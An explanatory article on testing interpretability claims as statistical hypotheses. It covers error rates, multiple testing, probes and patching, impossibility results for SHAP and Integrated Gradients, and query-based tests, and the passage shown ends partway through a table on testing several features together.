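# Testing interpretability claims as statistical hypotheses

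## What does it mean to test an explanation of a neural network?

Interpretability research studies how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights, which are set by training on example data. Developers choose the training procedure but not what the network learns, and the finished weights can't be read like a program. Researchers examine the network after training and make claims about it, such as that it relies on a certain input, or that a small group of its components produces a certain behaviour. Many of these claims have rested on a handful of striking examples. A smaller body of work treats them as statistical hypotheses, which means stating beforehand what evidence would count against a claim and working out how often the test gives the wrong answer.

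### From a claim to a test

Consider a bank whose model takes an applicant's income, debts, employment and postcode, predicts whether the applicant will default on a loan, and approves or refuses the application. The bank tells its regulator that the model ignores postcode.

To test this, the regulator needs a null hypothesis, the statement that a tester sets out to reject. Here it is "the model's decision does not depend on postcode". The alternative hypothesis is that a different postcode would change the decision for some applicants. The regulator also needs a test statistic, a number computed from evidence. She could draw 300 applicants at random from the bank's files, replace each postcode with another drawn at random, rerun the model with everything else unchanged, and count the decisions that change. Finally, she needs a decision rule, which here is to reject the null hypothesis if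 at least one decision changes.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) state this in general form in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. The null and alternative hypotheses are two sets of models that don't overlap and need not cover every possible model. The tester must judge from limited evidence which set a given model belongs to. In the loan case, the null hypothesis is the set of all models that give each applicant the same decision whatever the postcode.

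A statistical test can err in two ways. A type I error, or false positive, is the rejection of a null that is true. The regulator's test cannot produce one, because a model that ignores postcode never flips a decision when only the postcode changes. A type II error, or false negative, is the failure to reject a null that is false, and her test can produce this error. Suppose the decision flips for 1% of all pairs of applicant and replacement postcode. The chance that 300 random pairs contain no flip is 0.99 to the power 300, or about 4.9%. If the decision flips for only 0.1% of pairs, the same test misses the dependence about 74% of the time.

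The bank wants to assert the null, but a test can only reject one. The same problem arises with many interpretability claims. Finding no flips does not prove that there are none, so the bank can instead take "at least 1% of pairs flip" as its null. The p-value of a result is the probability, if the null were true, of evidence at least as extreme as the evidence observed. It is not the probability that the null is true. For zero flips in 300 pairs, the p-value is at most 0.049, just under the usual threshold of 0.05, so the bank may reject this new null and conclude that fewer than 1% of pairs flip. That claim is much weaker than "the model ignores postcode", but it has a known error rate.

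The test above concerns the decision to approve or refuse. A null about the predicted probability behind that decision has to be worded differently. *Interpreting Black Box Models via Hypothesis Testing* (Burns, Thomason and Tansey, 2020) points out that in a dense network, where every input feeds into the output, changing any input changes the output at least in some distant decimal place. The null "the predicted probability does not depend on postcode" is therefore false before anyone runs a test, and we learn nothing by rejecting it. A tester has to set a tolerance or, as the paper does, compare the observed output with the outputs that follow when uninformative values replace the feature.

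Another choice is the scope of the claim. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) distinguishes three claims: that a function does not depend on a feature anywhere, that it does not depend on the feature near a particular input, and that its slope in the feature is zero at a point. Each claim implies the next, but the reverse implications do not hold. For example, a model that approves everyone earning above 30,000 uses income, but its slope in income is zero at 50,000.

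### Many tests at once

Interpretability researchers seldom test one thing. Suppose a team screens 11,000 internal units of a network for a response to some concept, that 1,000 of them really do respond, and that the team rejects the null "this unit does not respond" whenever the p-value is at most 0.05. If the test detects four in five of the real responses, the expected counts are these:

| | Null rejected | Null not rejected | Total |
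|---|---|---|---|
| Null true (no response) | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |
| Null false (real response) | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Total | 1,300 | 9,700 | 11,000 |

The type I error rate is 500 out of 10,000, or 5%. Specificity, the probability of not rejecting a true null, is 95%. The type II error rate is 200 out of 1,000, or 20%, and sensitivity, also called power, is 80%. Each of these rates is calculated within a row of the table. But a reader of the team's paper sees only the column of 1,300 reported findings, of which 500, or 38%, are false. The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected value of that share. It can be far higher than the type I error rate, and it depends on how many real effects there were to find. If the team had screened only the 10,000 units that do not respond, testing at 0.05 would still have produced about 500 findings, all of them false.

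Two corrections are standard. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, here 0.05 by 11,000, or about 0.0000045. This keeps the probability of even one false positive at or below 5% but greatly reduces power. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no greater than the desired FDR times its rank divided by the number of tests, and rejects the nulls up to that point. At a desired FDR of 5%, the 800th smallest p-value in the example would have to be no more than about 0.0036 to meet this condition. As Burns and colleagues note, the procedure is guaranteed to control the FDR for independent tests and a large class of positively dependent ones, and a stricter variant handles arbitrary dependence.

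The multiple-testing problem grows as interpretability tools produce more candidate features. Maleki, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *High-Dimensional Statistics*, mention analyses that yield tens of millions of candidate features from a single type of method, and they call on statisticians to develop multiple-testing frameworks for work that screens thousands of neurons. But a correction helps only if the researcher counts every test she ran, including those she didn't report.

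### What the claims are about

The loan example concerned an input, but most of the field's claims concern things inside the network. The definitions below largely follow *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026).

An input feature is one item of a model's input, such as an income, a pixel or a word. A feature attribution gives each input feature a score meant to express how much it contributed to the output. Many attribution methods compute the score against a baseline, which is a reference input or a distribution of inputs that stands for "nothing in particular", such as an all-black image. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that a widely used family of attributions can do no better than guessing when used to test claims like the bank's, even though an attribution seems a natural test statistic for them.

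Each layer of the network turns one list of numbers, called activations, into another. The activations change with every input. A neuron is a single position in such a list, and many neurons respond strongly to several apparently unrelated concepts. Researchers use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to try to find units that each stand for one concept. An SAE is a second network whose units are called latents. It is trained to reconstruct the first network's activations by combining a few active latents from a very large set. In one common design, the researcher fixes the number active at a time, often between 32 and 150. She then looks at the inputs on which a latent is most active and writes a description, such as "legal language", which is a claim that may be wrong.

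A probe is a small classifier, often just a logistic regression, that researchers train to predict a property of the input from the network's activations. If a probe can accurately predict from a middle layer whether a sentence is in the past tense, tense is decodable from that layer.

A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers claim carries out a particular behaviour. In the best-known example, two attention heads help a small language model continue repeated sequences, such as by predicting C after "A B C A B". Attention heads are components that move information between positions in the text. An earlier head writes information about each token (a word or piece of a word) into the position that follows it. A later head uses this information to find the token that followed the earlier B, and copies it. Researchers usually evaluate a circuit by its faithfulness,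 which is how closely the circuit alone reproduces the full model's behaviour.

Evidence for circuits comes mostly from interventions, in which a researcher changes an internal value during a run and watches the output. Activation patching is the commonest. The researcher runs the model on a clean input and on a corrupted one that lacks some crucial piece of information, and then repeats the corrupted run with one activation copied in from the clean run. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, writes the result as a recovery score,

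recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted),

where each term is some measure of the behaviour, such as the model's preference for the right answer over a wrong one, and values outside the range from 0 to 1 count as 0 or 1. If the preference is 4 on the clean run, −4 on the corrupted run and 2 after patching, that one activation has restored three quarters of the behaviour.

### Where the randomness comes from

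In a drug trial, the data vary because patients vary, and a p-value describes what that variation could produce by chance. Most analyses treat a trained network as deterministic, meaning that the same input and intervention always give the same output. A test of an explanation therefore needs another source of randomness before it can have an error rate.

Bilodeau and colleagues treat both the model and the data as fixed. They define the specificity of a decision rule as its lowest value over every model in the null set, and its sensitivity as its lowest value over every model in the alternative set. The only randomness comes from the tester, who may toss a coin to decide. A tester who ignores the evidence and rejects with probability *r* has a specificity of 1 − *r* and a sensitivity of *r*. These always add up to one, so a rule is no better than guessing if its specificity and sensitivity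 add up to one or less.

Everywhere else, the experimenter supplies the randomness by sampling. The most familiar way is to sample inputs, as the regulator did with her 300 applicants. The error rates then hold for the population she sampled, the bank's past applicants, and may not hold for customers in a region where the bank has just opened. They also hold only for this one model. Running 300 sentences through one network samples only sentences, so a claim about what training generally produces would need several training runs.

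The experimenter can also sample interventions. The regulator did this when she picked replacement postcodes at random, and her result could change if she drew them only from neighbouring districts. Asiaee describes an experiment that swaps each internal coordinate between two runs with a fixed probability. A probability of 0.1 tests an explanation under mild disturbance, and 0.5 tests it under severe disturbance. The average scores from these two settings estimate different quantities, or estimands, and neither is the only correct measure of the explanation's fidelity. Asiaee therefore asks researchers to declare the distribution of interventions along with the distribution of inputs.

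The remaining option is to sample comparison systems. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), which takes its name from a brain-imaging study that found "responses" in a dead fish, recommends running the whole analysis again on systems that lack the claimed mechanism, for example copies of the network with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls these computational nulls. If *B* such systems produce *b* scores at least as high as the real network's, the p-value is

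p = (1 + b) / (B + 1).

With 99 random networks, of which two match the real one, p is 0.03. Burns and colleagues use the same formula but sample replacement inputs instead of networks. Adding one to the numerator and denominator keeps the type I error rate at or below the chosen threshold for any *B*, but it also means that p can never fall below 1/(*B* + 1). Twenty comparison systems are enough to bring p below 0.05 for one claim. To pass the Bonferroni threshold in the example of 11,000 units, the team would need roughly 220,000.

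Rejecting the null means something different under each of these choices, and a result can pass either test while failing the other. If the test is based on sampled inputs, a rejection means that the effect is unlikely to be an accident of which inputs the researcher used. If it is based on random networks, a rejection means that the method found more in the trained network than it finds in random ones, which contain nothing to find.

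### Associated, present, used

Much confusion in the field comes from testing one null hypothesis and then claiming to have rejected a different one. *The Dead Salmons* lists this among its failure modes as a mismatch between estimand and claim. In the bank's case, it is one claim that postcode is associated with default, another that the network contains information about postcode, and a third that the network uses postcode. Any of these can be true while another is false.

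Association between postcode and default is a fact about borrowers, so testing it does not require a network. Raskutti and colleagues separate the marginal null, that postcode by itself is statistically independent of default, from the conditional null, that postcode adds no information about default once the other features are known. If poorer districts have more defaults only because incomes there are lower, the marginal null is false and the conditional null is true. Some importance scores for models also provide evidence about association. One is conditional feature importance, which measures how much worse a model predicts when plausible substitutes replace a feature. According to *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (2024), a non-zero score implies that the feature and the label are dependent given the other features. A score of zero does not in general imply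 independence, because the model may have failed to learn a real relationship.

The regulator may care about another null hypothesis, that the model's *predictions* are independent of postcode. Raskutti and his co-authors identify independence between predictions and a protected attribute with the fairness criterion of demographic parity. A model that never receives the postcode passes any test of whether it uses that input, but it can still refuse far more applicants in some districts than in others because income and employment vary by district. The bank's statement would then be true even though the regulator's worry was justified.

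A probe can test whether information about a property is present in a network's activations. Maleki and colleagues describe it as a test of the null hypothesis that the activations and the property are independent, with the probe's accuracy as the evidence. Comparing that accuracy with chance can mislead, because a flexible enough probe can learn almost any labelling of its examples. Researchers therefore usually add a control task, training the same kind of probe on randomly assigned labels and subtracting its accuracy from the accuracy on the real ones. If a probe scores 92% on the real labels and 88% on random ones, it provides very little evidence that the activations encode the property. A low score doesn't show that the information is missing, since the probe may be too simple to extract it. Even a clean positive result doesn't show whether later parts of the network use the information.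 Barez and colleagues accept "this property is encoded" as a proper conclusion from a probe but reject "the model uses this property".

For use, the null hypothesis is that changing the value does not change the output, and testing it requires an intervention. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) shows that how well a probe can read a value from an activation can differ greatly from how much that activation affects the output. Huang and Chang trained a 12-layer vision model to count between one and ten simple shapes in an image, which it did without error. They then ran it on an image with two objects and on a copy with one of them removed. In the middle layers, they copied the activation at the position of the object that appears in both images from the two-object run into the one-object run, and the model's answer changed from one to two. Yet probes could recover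 the count only weakly from object positions in those layers. In the final layers, probes read the count from the object positions with over 90% accuracy, but patching those positions did not change the answer. These results come from 20 pairs of images in one small model with artificial data, so they show that both kinds of mismatch occur, but not how common they are in large language models.

Researchers have tried to test whether a model uses the information a probe finds by removing that information. In amnesic probing, they delete the direction the probe relies on from the activations and measure whether the model's performance suffers. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) credits this method with making the distinction between decodability and use explicit, since it showed that a property's decodability need not track its importance for the task. However, the method is not a clean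 test of use.

Testing whether a network uses a property by deleting it can mislead in both directions. If performance does not change, the network may hold a second copy of the information elsewhere or reach the same answer by another path. If performance drops, the deletion may have damaged something else.

SAE latents raise the same difficulty. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) used an enrichment test, which checks whether a latent is active more often where a concept occurs. None of the null features passed, which is excellent specificity by the standards of the previous pages. But when the experimenters switched off the latents that had passed, only some of them had an effect specific to their concept. Passing the enrichment test meant rejecting the null hypothesis that the latent and the concept are not associated. The null hypothesis that the network does not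 use the latent is separate, and testing it required switching the latent off.

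## Can an attribution score show whether a model uses a feature?

Standard software computes feature attribution scores automatically, so using them seems easier than intervening on a model. But a data scientist who concludes from a large score for postcode that the model uses postcode may be doing no better than guessing. Bilodeau and colleagues proved this for methods including SHAP and Integrated Gradients, two of the most popular.

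### How SHAP and Integrated Gradients divide up a prediction

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, uses a rule from game theory for dividing a joint profit among players. Suppose the bank's model uses only income and debt. It gives one applicant an approval score of 0.80 and past applicants, who serve as the baseline, an average of 0.50. If we keep her income but replace her debt with past applicants' debts, the average output is 0.70. If we keep her debt but replace her income with their incomes, it is 0.65. Adding income first and debt second credits income with 0.20 and debt with 0.10, while the opposite order credits each with 0.15. SHAP averages over all possible orders, so income scores 0.175 and debt 0.125.

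Integrated Gradients works with slopes. It follows a straight line from a baseline input *b* to the actual input *x* and measures, along the way, how steeply the output changes with each feature. The score for feature *i* is

IG_i = (x_i − b_i) × (average of ∂f/∂x_i along the line from b to x).

In practice, according to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), software approximates the average with somewhere between 20 and 300 steps.

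Both methods are complete, meaning the scores of all the features add up to the model's output on the input minus its average output on the baseline. In the example, 0.175 + 0.125 = 0.80 − 0.50. SHAP is complete because the credits add up to the whole difference for every ordering of the features, so their averages do too. Integrated Gradients is complete by the fundamental theorem of calculus, since adding up the slopes along a line gives the total change from one end to the other.

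Both methods are also linear. If a model is the sum of two simpler models, its scores are the sums of their scores. This is because both methods use only averages, differences and derivatives, which are all linear.

Both methods also give a score of zero to any feature that a function ignores. Combined with the properties above, this determines the scores for any model that is a sum of one-feature functions, f(x) = g₁(x₁) + … + g_d(x_d). The score of feature *j* is g_j at the input minus the average of g_j over the baseline, regardless of the other features.

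The version of SHAP above, which most software uses, draws the missing features independently of the known ones. A second version draws them from applicants who resemble this one, so a feature the model ignores can get a non-zero score just because it is correlated with a feature the model uses. The impossibility result for SHAP applies only to the first version.

### Three models with the same score

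Take a model with a single feature, on a scale where the applicant's value is 0 and the baseline is 1. Any complete method must return f(0) − f(1). Here are three such models, each a chain of straight lines through the values in its row:

| Behaviour near 0 | f(−0.2) | f(0) | f(0.2) | f(1) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Flat | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
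| Falling | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

A slightly higher value of the feature would help the applicant under the rising model, hurt her under the falling one and make no difference under the flat one. The score is 0.3 for all three because it depends on the function at only two points, where the models agree. Knowing the prediction f(0) as well would not help, because it is also the same for all three, at 0.5. A score of zero has the same problem. If f(1) were 0.5 for every model, all three scores would be zero, but the slopes near 0 would not change.

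Suppose the regulator wants to test the null hypothesis that the model is flat in this feature near the applicant, using only the attribution scores. Her test then assigns each possible list of scores a probability of rejecting the null. Whether she uses a simple threshold, a coin or a complicated formula, she must treat the three models alike because their scores are the same. If she rejects the null at a score of 0.3 with probability *r*, she is right about the flat model with probability 1 − *r* and about each of the others with probability *r*.

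### The general theorem

Bilodeau and colleagues extend this to any number of features and to any pair of hypotheses about how the model behaves near the input. For every complete and linear attribution method, and every test that sees only the scores, the worst-case specificity and sensitivity satisfy

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

In other words, the worst-case type I error rate is at least as high as the guaranteed power. (One passage of the paper attaches the names "type I" and "type II" to the wrong quantities, but this does not affect the theorem.)

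The theorem assumes that the baseline lies at least partly outside the neighbourhood that the hypotheses describe. If the baseline in the example were 0.1 instead of 1, the score would be f(0) − f(0.1), from which the regulator could learn something about the model near 0. The theorem also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough for a model's behaviour far from the input to vary independently of its behaviour nearby. Straight lines don't meet this condition because their slope is the same everywhere, so the regulator could calculate it from the score. Neural networks meet it easily. Many compute functions made of flat pieces joined at creases, and a modest number of pieces is enough.

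The proof constructs a model for any choice of local behaviour for each feature and any list of scores. The model is a sum of one-feature functions, each with the chosen behaviour near the input. Away from the input, we raise or lower each function until its baseline average differs from its value at the input by exactly the chosen score. By the rule for sums, the attribution method must return the chosen list, so every list of scores is compatible with every local behaviour.

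The bound follows from constructing two models with the same scores, one that satisfies the null and one that satisfies the alternative. A test that uses only the scores rejects the null for both models with the same probability *r*, so its specificity is at most 1 − *r* and its sensitivity is at most *r*. More computing power would not help, because the construction already assumes that the scores are exact.

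### Recourse and spurious features

The theorem applies directly to two practical uses of attribution. One is recourse, which means telling a person what she could change to get a better decision. A refused applicant wants to know whether raising a certain feature a little would help. It would help under the rising model in the table and hurt under the falling model, but the score is the same for both. The other use is finding spurious features, which correlate with the right answer in the training data but should play no part in the decision, such as a hospital's mark on an X-ray. Here the null hypothesis is that the output is insensitive to the feature. Both tasks depend on the model's output at nearby inputs, whether the tester asks about a change in the output or about its level, such as whether it stays below the approval threshold. Bilodeau and colleagues conclude that scores from a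 complete and linear method can do no better than guessing on either task.

Recourse is also a problem for other kinds of attribution. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, show that for some continuous models, no attribution method can meet two requirements at once. The first is that the scores point in a direction that gets the user a good enough outcome whenever one is within reach. The second is that the scores are continuous, so that people with nearly identical inputs get nearly identical explanations.

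A model as simple as f(x) = x² shows why. Suppose users want to raise the output by a certain amount and can change x only by a limited distance. Users well to the left of zero must move left, users well to the right must move right, and users near zero can move either way. A continuous score that is negative on the left and positive on the right must equal zero somewhere in between, where it gives no direction even though both would work.

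Integrated Gradients always gives continuous scores in these examples, so recourse fails. For f(x) = e^(−x²) with a baseline of 0, the score is f(x) − 1, which is negative everywhere except at 0. Fokkema and colleagues point out that a user far to the right who wants a lower output needs to move further right, but she would move left if she followed the negative score.

This conflict disappears if the acceptable inputs form a convex set, meaning that the straight line between any two of them stays inside the set. The direction to the nearest acceptable input is then both useful and continuous. A method could also avoid the conflict by reporting several directions instead of one. In both cases, the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues still applies to SHAP and Integrated Gradients, because it does not depend on continuity.

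### Plain gradients

The plain gradient, the slope of the model at the input, is linear but not complete, so the theorem does not apply to it. The gradients in the table are 1, 0 and −1, so they differ across the three models. Bilodeau and colleagues show that for a smooth model, the gradient always gives the right answer within a small enough neighbourhood.

The size of the neighbourhood depends on the model. Suppose the slope at the input is *s* and can change by at most β per unit of distance. The model's output then keeps rising, or keeps falling, for a distance of at least |*s*|/β. For example, if *s* is 1 and β is 10, the output keeps rising for a distance of at least 0.1. The proof chooses the neighbourhood separately for each model, so a guarantee for a whole class of models would need a common upper limit on β and a common minimum for |*s*|.

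Without such limits, the gradient can fail just as badly over any fixed distance. For example, f(x) = −x + 0.02 sin(100x) is a falling line with a tiny ripple. Its slope at 0 is +1, but its output at 0.2 is about 0.18 lower than at 0. A regulator who cared about changes of that size would draw the wrong conclusion from the gradient.

### Are the worst cases realistic?

Developers do not normally build networks to defeat SHAP, so a guarantee that fails in the worst case may still hold for the models people train. Bilodeau and colleagues answer this objection partly with an average-case result, in which the attribution has the wrong sign at least 25% of the time. This result is narrower than the main theorem, and its proof also assumes that the baseline has mean zero, a condition the paper does not state.

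A rough calculation shows how errors of this size can arise without an adversary. Suppose a one-feature model consists of *n* straight pieces of equal width between the baseline and an input above it, with each slope drawn independently from a normal distribution centred on zero. The score is proportional to the sum of all the slopes, while the behaviour near the input depends on the last one. The sum and the last slope have opposite signs with probability 25% for two pieces and about 33% for four. The probability approaches 50% as the number of pieces grows, because the last slope then has little effect on the sum.

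Real networks are less erratic than this, so we need measurements. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and computed attributions for 20 examples. They then compared the results of a test based on the scores with how the networks behaved near those examples. The test needs a threshold above which a score counts as large. Plotting its power against its type I error rate at every threshold gives a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. A perfect test reaches the top left corner. Guessing gives the diagonal, where power equals the type I error rate, which is also the bound in the theorem.

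For SHAP and Integrated Gradients, the curves lay near the diagonal. Three other methods did better than guessing in some settings, but not reliably: plain gradients, SmoothGrad (which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input) and LIME (which fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs on altered copies of the input).

These experiments are the best answer to the objection about realism, because nobody designed the networks to mislead. But they are small. Twenty examples per dataset are too few for a precise error rate, and ten networks trained on the same data are not ten independent pieces of evidence about networks in general. The experiments do show that near-chance performance occurs with ordinary training on more than one dataset.

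One could also answer the objection by asking which restrictions on a model would make its explanations useful. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, imagine someone who knows which class of functions a model belongs to and what it predicts for one input. An explanation of that prediction lets her rule out the functions in the class that would have produced a different explanation. Günther and colleagues call the explanation informative if the remaining functions are less complex as a group than all the functions in the class that share the prediction. They measure complexity by how well the functions in a group can fit randomly assigned labels.

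By this standard, gradients are uninformative over the class of all differentiable functions with bounded outputs. They remain uninformative even if the function stays within a tiny distance of a straight line, because a small ripple can give it any slope at the point of interest. Limiting how steep the function can be is not enough either. Gradients become informative only when the rate at which the slope changes is also limited, by the same β that the guarantee for gradients required above.

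SHAP scores are uninformative about decision trees of unlimited depth and informative about trees whose depth has a known limit, provided the group has to fit enough random labels. The scores are uninformative even about a sum of one-feature trees of unlimited depth. SHAP recovers exactly how much each feature's tree contributes at the input, but the tree's output can be anything a short distance away.

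This makes the impossibility theorem more general but also softens it, because a model whose gradient changes slowly enough escapes it. But few developers can state how fast a deployed network's gradient changes, and someone who does not know the limit cannot use it. Günther and colleagues suggest that developers could attach a certificate to the explanation, stating that the gradient varies no faster than a given rate within a given radius. The bank would then have to prove this about its model before the regulator could learn much from its attributions. Their analysis does not settle the question for Integrated Gradients, which covers larger regions than a gradient does and might behave differently.

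"Informative" is also a weak standard, because any reduction in complexity meets it, and meeting it does not give an error rate for any test. An explanation that is uninformative in this sense may still answer a narrow question. For example, a non-zero gradient proves that the model depends on the feature at that point, whatever the class of functions.

### Do attributions answer a different question?

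A defender of SHAP could accept all of this and reply that the score was never meant to describe how the model behaves near the input. In the one-feature example, 0.3 is exactly how much higher the model's output is for this applicant than for the baseline, which is consistent with the theorem.

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, make this defence precise. They show that eight popular methods all fit a linear model to the network's behaviour around an input. The methods differ in which altered inputs they use and how they measure the linear model's error. The plain gradient uses inputs a vanishingly small distance away. Integrated Gradients, with a baseline of zero, uses copies of the input scaled down by every factor between 0 and 1. KernelSHAP, the usual way of approximating SHAP, uses copies with random subsets of the features switched off.

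If the network is not linear, these fits will differ, and none of them is best everywhere. Han and colleagues prove that for any explanation that fits well in one neighbourhood, there is another neighbourhood where its error is at least as large as the worst error of the best linear model over the whole input space. Which method is most accurate therefore depends on which altered inputs matter. For the refused applicant, those are the inputs she could realistically have next year, and a line from an average applicant to her present circumstances might not include any of them.

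Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, prove that in general no single set of scores answers both questions. Their local requirement, for networks made of linear pieces, is that the scores stay the same as the input moves within one piece, since the model responds to changes in the same way throughout it. They also require completeness, in the broad sense that one can recover the output from the scores and the input. A linear function of *D* features has *D* weights and a constant, and *D* fixed scores are too few to encode these *D* + 1 numbers.

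Srinivas and Fleuret illustrate the conflict with a function of two features that equals x₁ + 3x₂ when both features are at most 1, and 3x₁ + x₂ when both are above 1. With a baseline of (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives the features scores of 10 and 6 at the point (4, 4), but 2.5 and 3.5 at (1.5, 1.5). The second feature therefore looks more important at (1.5, 1.5), even though the output is three times as sensitive to the first feature at both points. This happens because two thirds of the line from the baseline to (1.5, 1.5) lies in the region where the output is more sensitive to the second feature. Their own solution is to score the constants inside the network as well as the features.

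The defence succeeds, but it limits what the score can show. A complete score correctly accounts for the gap between one prediction and the baseline. Most people who consult it want to know what the model would do if something changed, which requires a different measurement. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question first and then querying the model directly.

### What scores can establish about use

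The bank originally claimed that its model ignores postcode altogether, not just near one applicant. The scores are of some use for testing this null hypothesis, because Integrated Gradients and the common version of SHAP assign a score of exactly zero to any feature the model never uses. If the regulator rejects the null whenever the exact score is not zero, she will never reject it wrongly, so her specificity is 1. Her sensitivity in the worst case is 0, because a model can use postcode and still have a postcode score of zero for the applicant she looks at. The two add up to 1, so her test is no better than guessing by the worst-case standard, even though every rejection is correct. She also learns little from a rejection, because this null is almost always false for a dense network that receives the postcode.

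A score of zero, or close to it, for every applicant in the files doesn't show that the model ignores the feature. Scientists often average the absolute SHAP values of each feature over a dataset and discard the features with the lowest averages. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) show in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* that this is unsafe. They constructed a model with two features and data that all lie on a ring. The output varies with the first feature, but that feature's SHAP value is zero at every point of the ring. This happens because SHAP mixes the features of different data points and so evaluates the model off the ring, where they chose the outputs to cancel the effect.

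The remedy is to compute the scores for the mixed inputs too. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that a feature's SHAP value is zero at every combination of feature values if and only if the model ignores the feature on all of those combinations. A data scientist can sample the combinations by shuffling each column of the data independently before running the usual software.

The guarantee is weaker for scores that are small but not zero. If a model has *d* features and outputs between 0 and 1, and the feature's average absolute score on the shuffled distribution is at most ε, then some function that ignores the feature matches the model with a mean squared error below d²ε. A constant already achieves an error of 0.25 or less for any such model, so with 20 features the bound is informative only if the average score is below about 0.0006. A similar bound holds for KernelSHAP, with an extra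 term for its sampling error.

Shuffling also creates applicants who could not exist, such as one with a very low income and a very large mortgage. If a model uses a feature only for combinations like these, the feature's score will be positive even though it never affects a real decision. Methods that randomise a feature while preserving its relationship to the others avoid this problem, but they have to model that relationship.

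Strongly related features cause a further problem when people rank features by their scores. If two features carry nearly the same information, the one a model mostly relies on may change from one training run to the next. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) contains a proof, formalised in the proof-checking language Lean, that no ranking can then be faithful to each model, stable from one model to the next, and complete. "Complete" here describes the ranking, not the rule that scores must add up. SHAP correctly computes the Shapley values of each model, but the models themselves differ, so a ranking from one of them is poor evidence of what the next one will use.

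## How many model queries does a direct test of feature use need?

A tester can change the feature, run the model again and see whether the output changes, instead of reading a score. Bilodeau and colleagues found that a few runs are enough for one feature of a smooth model, but the number needed grows exponentially with the number of features changed together.

### One feature

Suppose the regulator wants to know whether an applicant's approval score depends on his debt, which the bank has rescaled to run from 0 to 1. She considers a range of width *d* centred on his debt. Her null hypothesis is that the score is the same throughout this range. The alternative is that somewhere in the range it differs from his present score by at least *e*. She draws *n* debts at random from the range, reruns the model with each, and rejects the null if any score differs from his present one.

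A model could satisfy the alternative with a single narrow spike, which random draws would almost never hit. The test therefore needs a limit on how abruptly the output can change. The Lipschitz constant *L* is the smallest number for which

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L × |x − y|

holds for every pair of inputs *x* and *y*. If *L* is 1, moving the debt by 0.01 changes the score by at most 0.01. If *L* is 100, the same move could take the score from 0 to 1.

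Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the test has a specificity of 1 and

sensitivity = 1 − (1 − 2e/(Ld))^n.

The specificity is 1 for the same reason as in the postcode test. The formula for the sensitivity starts from a debt at which the score differs from its original value by *e*. The score still differs from that value at any debt within *e*/*L* of this one, so any query in this stretch, which has length 2*e*/*L*, reveals the dependence. A random draw from a range of width *d* lands in the stretch with probability 2*e*/(*Ld*), and the formula is 1 minus the probability that all *n* draws miss it.

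With *e* = 0.01, *d* = 0.05 and *L* = 1, each query has a 40% chance of revealing the dependence, and five queries give about 92% sensitivity. With *L* = 100, the chance per query is only 0.4%, and reaching 90% sensitivity takes about 575 queries. Since the test never rejects a true null, the regulator can repeat it for every feature and every applicant without correcting for multiple testing.

The paper's main text describes a test that rejects when an output moves by more than *e*. The formal version rejects on any change, and the formula depends on this, because a test with threshold *e* would never detect a spike exactly *e* high. In a dense network, however, the output nearly always changes in some distant decimal place, so the formal test would nearly always reject. The regulator can instead choose a tolerance *t* smaller than *e*, take as her null that the score never moves by more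 than *t*, and reject only if it does. The stretch where a query would detect the spike then shrinks to 2(*e* − *t*)/*L*. With a tolerance of 0.005 in the first example, she needs 11 queries for 90% sensitivity instead of 5.

The formula also assumes that the whole stretch lies inside the range. If the score changes only at the edge, half of the stretch falls outside, and she again needs 11 queries. Evenly spaced queries avoid this problem. With three of them, every debt in the range is within 0.0084 of a query, so with *L* = 1 they are certain to detect any dependence of size 0.01. She already has the score for the middle query, which is the applicant's actual debt, so she needs only two new ones.

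### Why smoothness does not rescue attribution scores

Bilodeau and colleagues point out that a limit on *L* does not also help SHAP and Integrated Gradients, even though the impossibility theorem relies on models that can behave one way near the input and another way further off. The rising, flat and falling models in the earlier table never have a slope steeper than 1 in either direction, yet all three have a score of 0.3. A single query with the feature at 0.1 separates them, since their outputs are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4.

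The limit on *L* helps the direct test because it rules out narrow spikes, which gives nearby queries a known chance of success. But between the input and the baseline, a smooth model's output can still drift back to whatever value produces the same score, unless the score is close to the largest that *L* permits. For example, if *L* = 0.3 and the score is 0.3, the output must fall in a straight line to the baseline.

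### Several features together

Testing ten features one at a time takes about 50 queries, but it can miss a dependence. Suppose a model approves anyone with a high salary or large savings. If an applicant has both, lowering either one alone doesn't change the decision, but lowering both would lead to a refusal. The regulator has to change features together to find such interactions.

Bilodeau and colleagues extend their theorem to *m* features. The null is now that the output does not depend on any of them within the range, and *L* limits the change in output relative to the largest change in any single feature. The revealing stretch becomes a cube with sides of length 2*e*/*L* inside a larger cube with sides of length *d*, so

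sensitivity = 1 − (1 − (2e/(Ld))^m)^n.

A query now has to land close enough in every feature at once. If the chance is 40% for each feature, it is 0.4 to the power *m* for all of them. With *e* and *d* as before, the formula gives these numbers of queries for 90% sensitivity:

| Features changed together | Chance per query, L = 1 | Queries, L = 1 | Queries, L = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 5 | 575 |
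| 2 | 16% | 14 | 144,000 |
| 3 | 6.4% | 35 | 36 million |
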